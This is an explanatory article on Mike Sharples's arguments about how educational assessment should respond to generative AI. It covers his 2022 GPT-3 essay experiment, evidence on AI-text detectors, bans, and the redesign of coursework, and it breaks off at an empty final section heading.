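# Mike Sharples on how assessment should respond to generative AI

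## How Sharples's view developed, 2022 to 2023

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code in response to an instruction. Students can use it to write the essays and reports that determine many of their grades at school and university, so teachers have to decide whether to forbid it, try to detect its use, or change the work they set. Mike Sharples, a British specialist in educational technology, brought this problem to a wide audience in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. He argued that teachers should rethink assessment and stop trying to beat the software.

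Sharples is emeritus professor of educational technology at the Open University, the British distance-learning university. *Generative AI for Teaching, Learning and Assessment*, his slides for a talk at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, lists a doctorate in AI and creative writing from the University of Edinburgh and about 300 books and papers. With Rafael Pérez y Pérez, a professor in Mexico City, he wrote *Story Machines* (2022), a book about programs that write fiction. His work on student essays grew out of the book. While thinking of ways to promote it, he realised that students could use the same kind of program for their coursework.

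### What the software does

Sharples used GPT-3, a program made by the American company OpenAI. It is a transformer, a kind of neural network, and in 2022 he usually called all such systems "transformers". In *Automated Essay Writing*, a commentary for the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, Sharples (2022) compared it to the text completion on a mobile phone. A phone uses the last few characters to predict the next word or two, while GPT-3 could use about 750 preceding words, enough to continue a whole story or student essay. Anyone could open an account, type some opening words into a web page and get the rest in seconds. ChatGPT later put the same kind of model behind a chat window, so a user could ask for an essay and then ask for changes.

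A plagiarism checker looks for passages that match existing sources and cannot detect who or what wrote a text. A transformer generates new sentences from patterns in the books, articles and web pages it was trained on, so the checker usually has nothing to match. Sharples put a GPT-3 essay through two checkers, and both rated it more than 95% original. A Google search found no earlier copy of any sentence. After he published the essay online, the same checkers stopped rating it as original because it now matched the published copy.

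### The learning-styles essay

That essay was on learning styles, the popular but disputed idea that each person learns best through a particular channel such as listening, looking or doing. Sharples typed "The construct of 'learning styles' is problematic because" and let GPT-3 continue. The commentary reprints the first attempt, which is about 350 words long. It opens with the claim that the construct ignores how learning styles come about. After a headed section on auditory, visual and kinaesthetic learners, it cites as evidence a study by "Dunn and Dunn (1997)", in which students moved from one category to another when the teaching changed. It adds that older students fitted several categories more often than younger ones did, and concludes that people adapt to how they are taught. Sharples then added the word "References" and resubmitted the text, and GPT-3 supplied a journal citation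 with volume, issue and page numbers.

Sharples judged that on the surface it was a "mediocre to good (though very short) student essay", correctly spelled, with a coherent argument and a cited source. When he checked the source, he found that the journal *Research in Education* exists but had no issue 7(2) in 1997. Dunn and Dunn did publish on learning styles, though not there, and Sharples could find no study in which they claimed that learning styles are flexible. Both the reference and the research behind it were made up, and the essay had no other evidence.

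Sharples presented the generated essay as graduate work in the LSE version of his argument and as undergraduate work in the journal. For a wider comparison, he cited a small exercise by the website EduRef.net, in which professors graded essays without knowing that a machine had written some of them. GPT-3 got a C in research methods, where the human essays got a B and a D, and a B- in law, where they ranged from A- to F. It failed creative writing. The exercise included too few essays to establish much, but the grades are consistent with the description "passable".

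Generating an essay with AI cost very little by any of Sharples's figures. He put the price at about one US cent per essay in a June 2022 version of the LSE post, and at about 50 cents in the journal. The rate he quoted from OpenAI, six cents for roughly 750 words, works out at 24 cents for a 3,000-word essay. An essay mill, a firm that sells assignments to order, might charge £400 for twenty pages.

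According to Sharples, GPT-3 made up the reference because transformers model language and have no store of checked knowledge. It could produce a citation in the right format, but it could not look up whether the paper existed or review what it had written.

### The argument before ChatGPT

Sharples first published the essay in a Twitter thread in May 2022, which had drawn 43,000 engagements by August. The thread already contained most of his later position. Sharples pointed out that students could submit AI-generated text without plagiarism software detecting it, and that teachers could add the words "Here is a short assessment of this student essay:" to have GPT-3 write the marker's comments too. He thought it did "an OK job", but the comments did not address the essay's meaning or identify the false reference. If AI both writes and marks essays, he concluded, "Nobody learns, nobody gains."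 He therefore argued that teachers should use the software for learning, for instance by having students criticise its essays and write better ones. He also asked whether an assignment that AI can answer helps anyone learn. He named peer assessment and "teachback", in which a learner explains a topic back to someone else, among the better options.

Sharples (2022) made the case to university readers in *New AI tools that can write student essays require educators to rethink*, a post of 17 May for the London School of Economics' Impact Blog. The LSE's summary of the post contrasts better teaching with an "arms race" between fraudsters and fraud detectors. In the June version, Sharples ends by hoping that teachers and policy makers will move from "setting assignments that machines can answer" towards assessment for learning, which helps students improve as well as grading them.

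The journal commentary, published on 2 August, is the fullest and most carefully worded statement from 2022. In it, Sharples predicted that using detection software was "likely to be a futile exercise". He also compared the essay generator to earlier devices that students adopted before their teachers did, such as pocket calculators, mobile phones and machine translation. He wrote that teachers and institutions respond in a predictable order: "ignore, resist, then belatedly accommodate". The problem was now too common to ignore and resistance looked futile, so the practical question was how to accommodate it.

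One answer was to move essays into supervised exams, but Sharples found these "formal and time consuming". The other was to set reflective, contextualised work that "could not be generated by AI", such as a report on a student's own research project followed by a reflection on the teacher's feedback. This is the boldest claim in the commentary, and Sharples reported no test of it. Another experiment in the same article gives some reason to doubt it. He gave GPT-3 only the title of a real paper and used it to generate an abstract, an introduction, a discussion and references, 2,200 words in under five minutes. He doubted that the result would get past an editor, but a program that can fabricate a research paper can presumably also fabricate a project report, at least one that would convince a reader who had not watched the project.

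In September, Sharples and Pérez y Pérez (2022) repeated the claim almost word for word in *Transform learning with AI*, another LSE post, recommending assignments that "cannot be generated by AI". Their tone was milder on other points. Sharples had insisted in the thread that the time to rethink assessment was now, but the September post says "maybe it is time". They also gave exams a place, which counts against describing Sharples as an opponent of them. They wrote that universities could let students use any tool they liked for some assignments and keep others free of AI, "say, in an invigilated exam".

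### After ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the date that the University of Greenwich's *Rethink Thine Assessment* treats as the dividing line for assessment. Six days later, the learning-styles essay reached a general readership through Marche's (2022) article in *The Atlantic*, *The College Essay Is Dead*, also titled *Will ChatGPT Kill the Student Essay?*. Marche asked readers to imagine themselves as a professor of pedagogy with a new piece of student work, and quoted the opening paragraph that GPT-3 had written for Sharples that spring.

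In *Education.ai*, a 2023 feature for the magazine of the university-rankings company QS, Civinini wrote that Sharples had generated the essay with "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Sharples had used GPT-3, and he had published the experiment, the warning about plagiarism software and the call to rethink assessment more than six months before ChatGPT came out.

In 2023 he was much in demand as a speaker, and at first his message hardly changed. In the abstract of a talk on 8 March for SEDA, a British association for staff who develop university teaching, Sharples (2023) described the new systems as "language models not knowledge bases". But the models were improving, and in the QS feature he told Civinini that the newest version wrote more plausibly and referenced more accurately. He added that universities had told him that "the standard essay is dead now, for coursework".

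His slides for a talk at Durham, *Generative AI and academic writing*, show the same improvement. Sharples repeated the learning-styles experiment with a fuller prompt, asking for 500 words at master's level with academic references. One result has four references, and he labelled its faults "Invented research study" and "Fake academic paper". The other has eight references and no such labels. By October 2024 he was showing only the second. Markers could no longer count on finding a fabricated source, which had been the most memorable thing about the 2022 essay.

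His own interest was also shifting away from essays. His June paper, *Towards social generative AI for education* (Sharples, 2023), mentions the detection of AI-written essays only as one of the "current concerns" before turning to AI as a partner in group learning. He draws on Gordon Pask, an early theorist of AI in education who saw learning as conversation, and proposes roles for ChatGPT such as an opponent in debate or a helper in design. He also applies his earlier objection to this new setting, arguing that a system that starts every chat afresh and cannot reflect on its output is not yet a full participant in learning.

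### Four responses

In his 2023 talks, Sharples also replaced the sequence of ignoring, resisting and accommodating with a choice of four responses, each with a drawback.

- **Ban.** Confident students will carry on using AI and will challenge decisions that rest on AI detectors, the programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text.
- **Evade.** Invigilated exams are costly and limited, and asking students to declare their use of AI will become harder.
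- **Adapt.** Teachers need new methods of assessment, and institutions need new policies and guidelines.
- **Embrace.** Building trust takes a long time.

The older scheme described the stages institutions tend to go through, while the newer one lists options they can choose from. "Ignore" has gone, resistance has become banning or evading, and accommodation has become adapting or embracing. The drawbacks listed for banning and evading are mostly reasons to expect them to fail, while those for adapting and embracing are the work and time they take. Sharples was steering his audience towards adapting or embracing, as he had been since the thread.

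Sharples's use of "Nobody learns, nobody gains" changed over the same period. In May 2022 it referred to AI writing and AI marking. It still did in the August commentary, but there it ended a passage on detection. On the Durham slides Sharples applied it to students who use generators, institutions that use detectors and students who then evade the detectors, and he added an exception for "the companies that harvest data".

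Sharples's advice on policy changed less. Both the Durham slides and *Generative AI for Teaching, Learning and Assessment*, his slides for an October talk in Macau, include a list headed "Emerging policy and strategy", and the two lists overlap heavily. In them, "authentic" assessment means tasks in which students apply what they know to realistic situations, and AI literacy means understanding how AI systems produce their output and being able to use and criticise it.

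| Advice in the list | Durham, 2023 | Macau, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Change written tasks so that AI finds them harder to generate | Yes | No |
| Move towards authentic assessment, such as project work | Yes | Yes |
| Set guidelines on AI for students and staff | Yes | Yes |
| Help students develop strategies for effective learning | Yes | Yes |
| Help students become AI literate | No | Yes |
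| Explain how to acknowledge the use of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Manage suspected breaches of the guidelines | Yes | Yes |
| Consider redesigning assessment for the next academic year | Yes | No |

The first row is weak evidence that Sharples retreated. It goes from tasks that AI "could not" do in 2022 to tasks that are only "harder" for it in the Durham slides, and then the line disappears. But Sharples was relaying policy as it emerged, and both sets of slides give the same web link as the source. He may have dropped the line because the source changed, or just to shorten a slide. He had also recommended AI literacy before Macau, at the end of the Durham talk. In the Karolinska slides, he put the shorter list under the heading "Adapt", which suggests that he endorsed it as well as reporting it.

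### The later record

In *Generative AI and Education* (October 2024), Sharples kept all four responses, with the same drawbacks, and gave a policy list close to the Macau one. He added that generative AI was an "arrival technology", a term he borrowed from researchers at MIT, meaning one that nobody in education planned for and that students brought in themselves.

Sharples's statements from 2025 are short and mostly about institutions. On Bluesky, he shared a round-up of studies linking over-reliance on AI with weaker critical thinking, and he criticised companies whose tutoring systems aim to replace human teachers. On 17 July 2025 he announced a journal paper, *A systems approach to AI and education in a post-digital world*. He summarised it as saying that AI is "not a single tool but a series of disruptions", and that education needs more resilience and stronger policy to cope with them.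 No later dated statement has been found so far, including any from 2026.

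## Whether to detect or ban AI use

Teachers who want to keep setting the same essays can try to detect AI-written ones, or they can ban AI and rely on students to comply. Sharples doubted that either would work, and his case against bans depends partly on his case against detection. He formed his view of detection in 2022, when detectors were poor, and the best ones have improved considerably since.

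### The argument against detection

Sharples began with plagiarism checkers, which miss generated text because it copies nothing. *Has ChatGPT signalled the end of assessment as we know it?* (Kolade, 2023) reported a small trial that broadly supports this. Kolade and colleagues gave ChatGPT a typical assignment brief from five separate accounts and ran the essays through Turnitin, a widely used checker. The first essay from each account matched existing text by between 4% and 24%, and much of the overlap was the wording of the brief. But five more essays from the first account matched by 86% to 99%, because Turnitin already had that account's first essay on record. A checker may therefore flag repeated ChatGPT output, but it is unlikely to flag a student who submits one fresh essay.

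AI detectors score a text on statistical patterns common in machine writing, such as predictable word choices. Sharples objected that a detector good enough to do this "could frequently be outwitted by an equally powerful AI text generator". If one program can recognise these patterns, another can avoid them, and detector makers must then find new ones. He called this a "futile computational arms race". His argument is one of principle, and "frequently" allows that detectors may work some of the time.

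Sharples ran only one trial of machine detection himself, using GPT-3. He gave it the learning-styles essay and asked whether a human or a computer had written it. GPT-3 replied that a computer seemed more likely, because the language was technical and did not flow. That was correct, but he got a similar answer about the introduction to one of his own highly cited papers, which GPT-3 described as having a "somewhat stilted, awkward style of writing". The trial is a good reason not to ask a chatbot who wrote an essay, but it is very weak evidence about detectors because it covered only two texts and used a program that was not built for detection.

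Sharples also argued that human markers do no better than machines. He relied on the EduRef exercise, in which the professors also wrote similar comments on GPT-3's essays and on human ones. But nobody had asked them to look for machine writing, so the exercise cannot show whether a suspicious reader would spot it. He also quoted a 2021 study by Uchendu and colleagues, which is much better evidence because it tested detection directly. It found that people recognised machine text "at chance level" and that automatic methods were not yet good enough for critical uses. This supports calling detection unreliable in 2021, but it does not show that detection had to stay unreliable.

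### Evidence from 2023 and 2024

By the time Sharples spoke in Macau in October 2023, AI detectors had been released, and his slides said that they "have low reliability". OpenAI's classifier wrongly labelled 9% of human writing as AI and, according to Kolade, recognised only 26% of AI-written text. Turnitin, which by then also sold a detector, claimed fewer than 1% false positives, meaning students' own work wrongly flagged as AI-written. This figure was the company's own and applied only to documents in which the tool found more than 20% AI writing.

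Sharples also cited *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

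The likely reason is that many detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary, which makes their prose more predictable and so more like a machine's. To test this, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average rate of false flags fell to about 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%.

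Liang and colleagues warned that their samples were small and that most of the detectors were based on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Sharples did not mention this warning. In his October 2024 slides, he still called detectors "unreliable" and cited only the same 2023 study as support.

The 2024 slides include much stronger evidence about human markers. In a blind test at the University of Reading, Scarfe and colleagues submitted undergraduate work written entirely by GPT-4. The markers failed to notice 94% of it, and on average it scored half a grade boundary higher than real students' work. The test covered five modules, according to *The Perfect Storm* (2026), a report by the Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), which reviews standards in British higher education. Unlike the EduRef exercise, this was ordinary marking in a real examination system, where markers had no particular reason to be suspicious.

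Readers are somewhat better at spotting AI writing when asked to look for it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, showed five admissions officers at an American master's programme up to 100 application essays each, half of them classed as AI-written. The officers were right 68% of the time when they leaned towards "AI" and 70% of the time when they leaned towards "human". "Right" means agreeing with GPTZero, a commercial detector, since nobody knew for certain who had written the essays. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. An Open University marking study has also tried training markers, but on the admissions officers' figures, almost a third of the essays an untrained reader suspected would be honest work.

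### What a flag can justify

How far a university can trust an AI detector's flag depends on the detector's error rates and on how many students are using AI. Suppose a university receives 1,000 scripts and AI wrote 200 of them.

| Detector | AI scripts flagged, of 200 | Honest scripts flagged, of 800 | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier: catches 26%, with 9% false positives | 52 | 72 | 58% |
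| A better detector: catches 90%, with 1% false positives | 180 | 8 | 4% |

A flag from OpenAI's classifier raises the chance that a script is AI-written from 20% to 42%, so a flagged student is still more likely to be honest than not. No university could fairly accuse someone on that basis. The classifier also misses 148 of the AI-written scripts. The better detector is right about 24 times in 25. Its flag is a good reason to ask a student for drafts or for a conversation about the essay, but a university that penalised students on a flag alone would still punish eight honest ones.

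The share of false flags rises as cheating gets rarer. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 scripts, the better detector would flag 18 of them and about 10 honest ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. Small error rates also add up over a degree. If 1% of honest work is falsely flagged and the errors are independent, a student who hands in 20 honest pieces of work has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. The errors are probably not independent, because a detector that mistakes a student's style for AI writing once may well do it again. False flags would then fall on fewer students, several times each.

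*Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, separates three tasks: classifying a text as more machine-like or more human-like, tracing how someone produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. A detector does the first, but a misconduct panel needs something closer to the third. A score of "98% AI-generated" does not show who wrote the text or under what conditions, even if everyone agrees on what the 98% refers to.

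### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

On unedited text, the best current products do better than the second row of the table. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews and novels, and had four AI models write matching versions. They tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. None wrongly flagged more than about 2% of the human passages in any genre, or missed more than 7% of any model's output. Both of Pangram's error rates were close to zero. These results are slightly optimistic because Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's threshold on the same passages. At an ordinary fixed threshold, all three still had false positive rates below 1%, but Originality.ai missed more than a third of the text from one AI model.

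Free detectors can be far worse. In the same comparison, an open-source detector trained on GPT-2's output wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human writing, depending on the genre. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates on the same documents ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by humans raised the scores from some detectors and lowered those from others. Claims about whether detectors are reliable therefore mean little unless they name the product.

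None of this was student coursework. The closest match is the admissions study, where applicants each wrote at least five short essays. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero falsely flagged 0.8% of applicants who wrote their essays before ChatGPT, and Pangram 0.3%. They found no higher rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English test, so these two products did not show the bias that Liang and colleagues found in 2023. But applicants to a competitive master's programme presumably write more fluent English than many first-year students, so the result may not hold at a university with a weaker intake.

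The research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions of all three products available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. When AI models wrote from a simple prompt, the detectors caught almost all of the passages. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing. The passages were all about 500 words long, and Epoch AI did not test manual editing or paraphrasing tools.

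Detectors still make serious errors on text edited with AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used 642 published research abstracts to test detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015. But when an AI model polished authors' own abstracts, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the product and the period. Karr and colleagues use this polishing to represent help that a university might permit. Their instructions allowed more rewriting than a grammar check would, so the figures may be too high for a student who only corrects mistakes. The same two detectors missed almost all AI text that had been put through software designed to disguise it. A student who openly uses AI to tidy up an essay could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the essay and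 hides it.

These results fit Sharples's idea of an arms race quite well. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram could still detect AI text disguised with one tool, while GPTZero often failed. In 2026, Karr and colleagues found that both detectors failed against another disguising tool. The two studies used different tools and texts, so they don't show that either detector got worse over time. But Jabarian and Imas expect the arms race to continue, and they recommend regular public audits of detectors, modeled on bank stress tests.

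A detector can be useful now even though the arms race with generators means that none is permanently secure. Most students use ordinary chatbots, not generators built to defeat Turnitin or Pangram. A good commercial detector will catch most students who paste in a plain chatbot essay, but it will miss many who work to disguise one. "Futile" was a fair description of detectors in 2022 but is too strong for the best ones now. Their results can support an inquiry into a full-length piece of work if the university has banned all use of AI in the writing and staff follow up by looking at drafts and talking to the student. Where the rules allow AI editing, a flag may show only that the student used AI as permitted.

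British universities have not agreed on whether to use AI detectors. The QAA found some investing in them as one part of a wider policy and others refusing to use them. Its reviewers generally accepted either approach where it fitted the university's other rules. Some staff at its discussions thought detection was futile. Students were less ready to give up on it because, although they feared false accusations, many also wanted universities to catch people who broke the rules.

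### Bans in assessed work

A ban on AI in coursework has to be enforced, and Sharples expected confident students to defy it and contest any accusation. He added that less confident students might stop using even grammar checkers, machine translation and AI-based search engines. Sharples called this a "new digital divide" and concluded that all students need clear guidance. He made the same point in Civinini's 2023 article, where Sarah Eaton, an academic integrity researcher at the University of Calgary, added that students will need to work with AI after they graduate.

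Some evidence supports his picture of the cautious student. The QAA heard from staff at a university whose disability service encourages dyslexic students to use Grammarly, a writing aid that now also generates text. Some of those students had begun to worry about whether they were allowed to use it and what they had to declare. Other students told the agency that they hesitated to admit even permitted use, and some knew people who deliberately added mistakes to their work to make it look human.

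A ban would also now forbid what nearly all students do. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute and its sponsor Kortext, which has its own AI study tools. They found that 94% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% two years earlier. The 94% is not a measure of cheating, since it includes uses such as having a concept explained, the most common at 61%. A quarter had included AI text in their work after editing it, and 12% had included it unedited. But the QAA cites a survey of more than 6,500 UK students in which 30% said they did not use generative AI at all, so "nearly all" may be too high.

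Stephenson and Armstrong found that fear of being accused of cheating was still among the most common reasons students gave for avoiding AI, although fewer gave it than in 2025. They also found that students from better-off households were more likely to use AI to generate text, by 59% to 51%. Most universities in the survey had no general ban, so some divide exists without one. Nobody seems to have measured whether a ban widens it.

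In the American admissions study, a master's programme made applicants sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, but did not run their essays through a detector. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that AI had mainly written. Sharples's prediction that many people would ignore a ban seems right in this case, but his worry that people who obeyed it would lose out looks less certain. AI improved the essays, especially their grammar and style, yet in the 2023 and 2024 cycles each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjustment for hundreds of other characteristics. Isley and colleagues cannot rule out that an unmeasured difference between applicants explains this. If the penalty is real, it probably came from readers who marked down essays that sounded like AI. That would be an unfair way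 to enforce a ban, since those readers would also have misjudged some honest applicants.

### The school bans of September 2026

The two largest school districts in the United States announced a different kind of ban in the first week of September 2026. New York City's bars nearly 600,000 children, from nursery classes to eighth grade, from using generative AI in school for one year. The city argues that children need teachers and each other and should work through hard problems themselves, and it wants a year to study the effects (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, and there are exceptions for assistive technology, multilingual learners and career courses such as computer science. High school students get two 45-minute classes a year on AI literacy, and up to 50,000 of them can join supervised pilots.

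Los Angeles went further and stopped access to AI for students of all ages. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that the moratorium applies to school devices for the 2026–27 school year. Before the moratorium, according to the education news site K-12 Dive, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after taking a course in digital citizenship. The district is reviewing how schools use AI and what safeguards they need.

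Sharples's objections do not really answer the arguments for these bans. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, published in Education Week, Klein (2026) quotes Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families. Jones pointed out that AI's effects on students are largely untested and that it raises privacy problems, and she hoped a moratorium would give people time to work out what would make a product safe for schools. The evidence on learning is mixed. Axios mentions studies in which AI tutors helped students and others that link AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. Given that evidence, a pause is reasonable for a ten-year-old who is still learning to write, but less obviously so for an undergraduate who will soon be using AI at work.

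Enforcement also differs, because a district can block chatbots on its own devices without using a detector to judge who wrote a piece of work, so no child is accused because of a score. But it cannot block everything. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein that generative AI is now in search engines, presentation software, translation apps and programs that read text aloud. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries at the top of search results, but students will still see them. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for caution about AI, called this "a lazy argument" for giving up on a ban, and thought that restrictions could push companies to remove the worst features.

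A classroom ban does little to keep AI out of homework essays. Children with a phone or computer at home can still use a chatbot, while those without one cannot, which is a plainer digital divide than the one Sharples described. For unsupervised work, the school has to trust either the student or a detector. It can be more confident of keeping AI out when students write under supervision, as Sharples and Pérez y Pérez suggested in 2022 for some university assignments.

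## Redesigning assessed work

If a university can't keep AI out of unsupervised essays, it can change what it asks students to do. Sharples recommended this from the start, and by 2023 he was showing audiences several specific designs. The right design for a course depends on what the teacher wants to find out about the students.

### Deciding what to measure

In his 2022 commentary, Sharples gave three reasons why teachers still rely on essays: they are easy to set, test depth of understanding, and train students to express an argument. An essay written at home still provides the training if the student does the writing, but it is now poor evidence of understanding. Sharples suggested that teachers could concentrate on critical reading, accuracy, argument and structure when marking work where AI is allowed, and on style, expression, voice and personal reflection where it is not. Part of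 this advice has dated, because chatbots now structure essays well, so some of the marks for structure would reward the chatbot's work.

The Open University's *Generative AI and Assessment toolkit v2* (2026), a staff guide that Sharples did not write, asks teachers to decide whether an assignment measures recall, reasoning, judgement or fluent writing. AI is good at explaining core concepts and summarising established arguments, so an unsupervised assignment that requires only this no longer tests whether the student knows the material. A teacher who wants to assess judgement could ask students to compare two sources and justify choosing one. AI can write a justification too, but the marker at least has some reasoning to assess.

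### Trying the assignment on AI

Teachers can find out how vulnerable an assignment is by having an AI system answer it and marking the result. Researchers at the Open University did this between March and July 2024. As they explain in *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments*, they mixed ChatGPT-4's answers with students' answers from before generative AI was in wide use. The Association of Colleges reported in its *Student report* that each set of 16 scripts had ten by students and six by AI. Forty-three markers graded 944 scripts, covering 59 questions of 17 types, and flagged any they thought AI had written.

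NCFE, the awarding body that funded the study, reports in its summary, *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University*, that AI passed 58 of the 59 questions. Its marks did not depend on the subject, but they were especially high at level 3, the standard of A-levels, and lower at levels 4 to 6, which cover the three years of an English bachelor's degree. The one question it failed required an activity plan that applied specific module material, and the markers had unambiguous guidance on what to reward.

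The researchers rated writing for a particular audience, observation by the learner, and reflection on work practice as the most robust types of task, but AI could still pass all three. This contradicts Sharples's 2022 claim that AI could not generate reflective, contextualised assignments. OU News' *New report recommends better assessment design to tackle potential AI threat* adds that reflection on work practice is more robust only if students have to give evidence of specific examples. The study tested individual questions, not Sharples's whole sequence of project, report, feedback and reflection. That sequence may be somewhat harder to fake, although a student can paste a teacher's feedback into a chatbot as easily as an essay question.

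Halfway through the marking, the markers took a short course on recognising AI answers. Afterwards they caught more of them, except at level 3, but they also wrongly flagged more students' work. The features they had learned to look for also appeared in students' own answers, particularly weaker ones. NCFE's summary therefore recommends that students whose answers have these features, whether or not AI wrote them, get help with study skills before any misconduct process begins.

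AI models have improved since GPT-4, so the study probably understates what a student could get past a marker now. The Open University's 2024 toolkit recommended module-specific content, reflection, critical thinking, "human skills" such as empathy, and authentic tasks. The 2026 version calls these strategies "no longer sufficient" and warns that no assessment is "AI-proof". It advises staff to combine them with assessment of the process of the work and of critical AI literacy. It reports no test of these added strategies, though, and a chatbot can write a plan, a rough draft and a commentary on how the plan became the draft.

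A teacher can run a small version of the 2024 study on a single assignment. The teacher generates several answers with a current AI system, mixes them with old student scripts and asks a colleague to mark them all. The system should get the module notes and marking criteria as well as the question, since students have those too. If its answers earn good marks, the question or the marking guidance needs rewriting.

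### Sharples's task designs

In 2022, Sharples set out a design that begins with each student doing an independent research project. The student writes a report on the project, the teacher gives feedback, and the student then writes a critical reflection on the feedback and on the issues the project raised. The teacher sees the student's thinking in both pieces and can ask about the report before marking the reflection.

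In his Macau slides of October 2023, Sharples recommended multimodal, process-based and authentic assignments. A multimodal assignment might start from a video or practical lab work, or ask for an illustration, concept map or storyboard as part of the answer. His process-based example was project work assessed in stages, with a reflective document.

Sharples's multimodal suggestions were already vulnerable when he made them. In the same talk, he said GPT-4 could interpret images and listed several programs that generate them. A storyboard is therefore not much safer than an essay. Lab work is safer because students have to do it in person and staff can watch.

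His most detailed example is a "critical incident account", which he adapted from a Heriot-Watt University guide to authentic assessment. Students choose two incidents that required professional judgement from a recent placement, lab activity or group project. They write up to 1,000 words on each, in five parts.

| Part of the account | Word limit |
|---|---|
| Describe the background to the incident | 100 |
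| Outline the actions taken and the reasons for them | 200 |
| Explain what learning from the course guided those choices, with at least two references to scholarly literature | 200 |
| Give the outcomes and say what you would do differently | 300 |
| Reflect on what you learned about yourself | 200 |

This is a good exercise for a trainee nurse or teacher, who will have to justify decisions at work. It has an obvious weakness as a defence against AI, because a student could have a chatbot invent both incidents, and a marker who was not on the placement would struggle to tell. Students have to describe the incidents in detail but don't have to show that they happened. A teacher could partly fix this by asking for a lab log or a placement supervisor's confirmation, though neither would show who wrote the reflection.

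### Deciding what to do in person

Sharples was wary of moving all assessment into the exam hall. He listed invigilated exams under "evade" and told Civinini that both invigilated and oral exams were costly and unsustainable in the long term. His recommended designs included oral examination, but only "where misconduct suspected".

Oral exams for 200 students at 15 minutes each take 50 hours, or 100 hours of staff time with two examiners, not counting timetabling and writing up the results. If staff suspect ten students and examine only those, the orals take two and a half hours.

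Limiting orals to students under suspicion works only if staff suspect the right students. Markers at Reading missed nearly all the AI scripts in the blind test, so most students who submit AI work would never face an oral. A university could also examine a random sample. Examining twenty students would take five hours, and being called in would not be an accusation.

Sharples's preferred designs also take a lot of staff time. Giving each of 200 students an extra 15 minutes of feedback on a project report takes 50 hours, the same as the orals. The feedback probably teaches the students more, but the oral is better evidence that they understand what they handed in. A department with time for only one has to decide which it needs more.

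The Open University suggests less formal kinds of questioning, such as tutorials, questions from other students and short recorded explanations, although a student can record an explanation by reading a script that AI wrote. *International approaches to the assessment of writing in the age of AI* (Holmes Mackinnon, 2026) describes schemes that link a piece of writing to an oral presentation, where a student who did not do the writing may struggle. But Sarah Eaton told Civinini that oral exams clash with efforts to standardise marking, and people at the QAA's discussions worried that they could disadvantage some students.

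### Scotland's supervised first drafts

Since 2024–25, pupils in Scotland taking National 5, Higher or Advanced Higher English have had to write the first draft of their portfolio piece in class, under supervision. They then continue more independently, and the teacher can compare the final version with the draft.

In autumn 2025 the exam body surveyed 425 teachers and lecturers and 1,176 pupils and students about the change. *Evaluation of the changes to English writing assessment* (Hill, 2026) reports the results.

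| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| *Teachers and lecturers* | | |
| The changes make me more confident that work is the learner's own | 43% | 36% |
| The changes make the assessment more reliable | 46% | 35% |
| Practice is more consistent across schools and colleges | 24% | 47% |
| The changes have caused significant logistical problems | 75% | 12% |
| *Pupils and students* | | |
| Writing the first draft in class is fair to everyone | 52% | 27% |
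| It felt supportive | 53% | 17% |
| It felt stressful | 49% | 23% |
| It made it hard to do my best work | 44% | 26% |

Teachers complained most about lost teaching time, which one teacher estimated at a week or more per class. They also had to find supervised time for pupils who had been absent, and some schools had too few computers. Some benefits had little to do with AI. More pupils handed work in on time, and a few teachers thought the class time helped pupils with difficult home lives.

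The redraft is the weak point, because teachers told Hill that pupils could still use AI after the supervised stage. Some thought this defeated the purpose. A teacher who sees a much better second draft can't be sure whether the pupil used AI, because second drafts are supposed to be better. The respondents chose to take part, so people with strong views may be over-represented, but the objection doesn't depend on how many raised it.

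SQA (2025), now Qualifications Scotland, reported that the supervised draft "did not affect performance" in Higher English in its first year. If AI had been raising many pupils' marks and the new rule had stopped it, marks should have fallen, unless the extra support in class made up the difference. Perhaps few pupils had been using AI in a way that helped their marks, or perhaps they kept using it when they redrafted. Qualifications Scotland believes the approach is working well at present. The survey supports a more modest view, that a supervised draft gives some teachers useful evidence but takes up considerable lesson time.

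### Working critically with AI output

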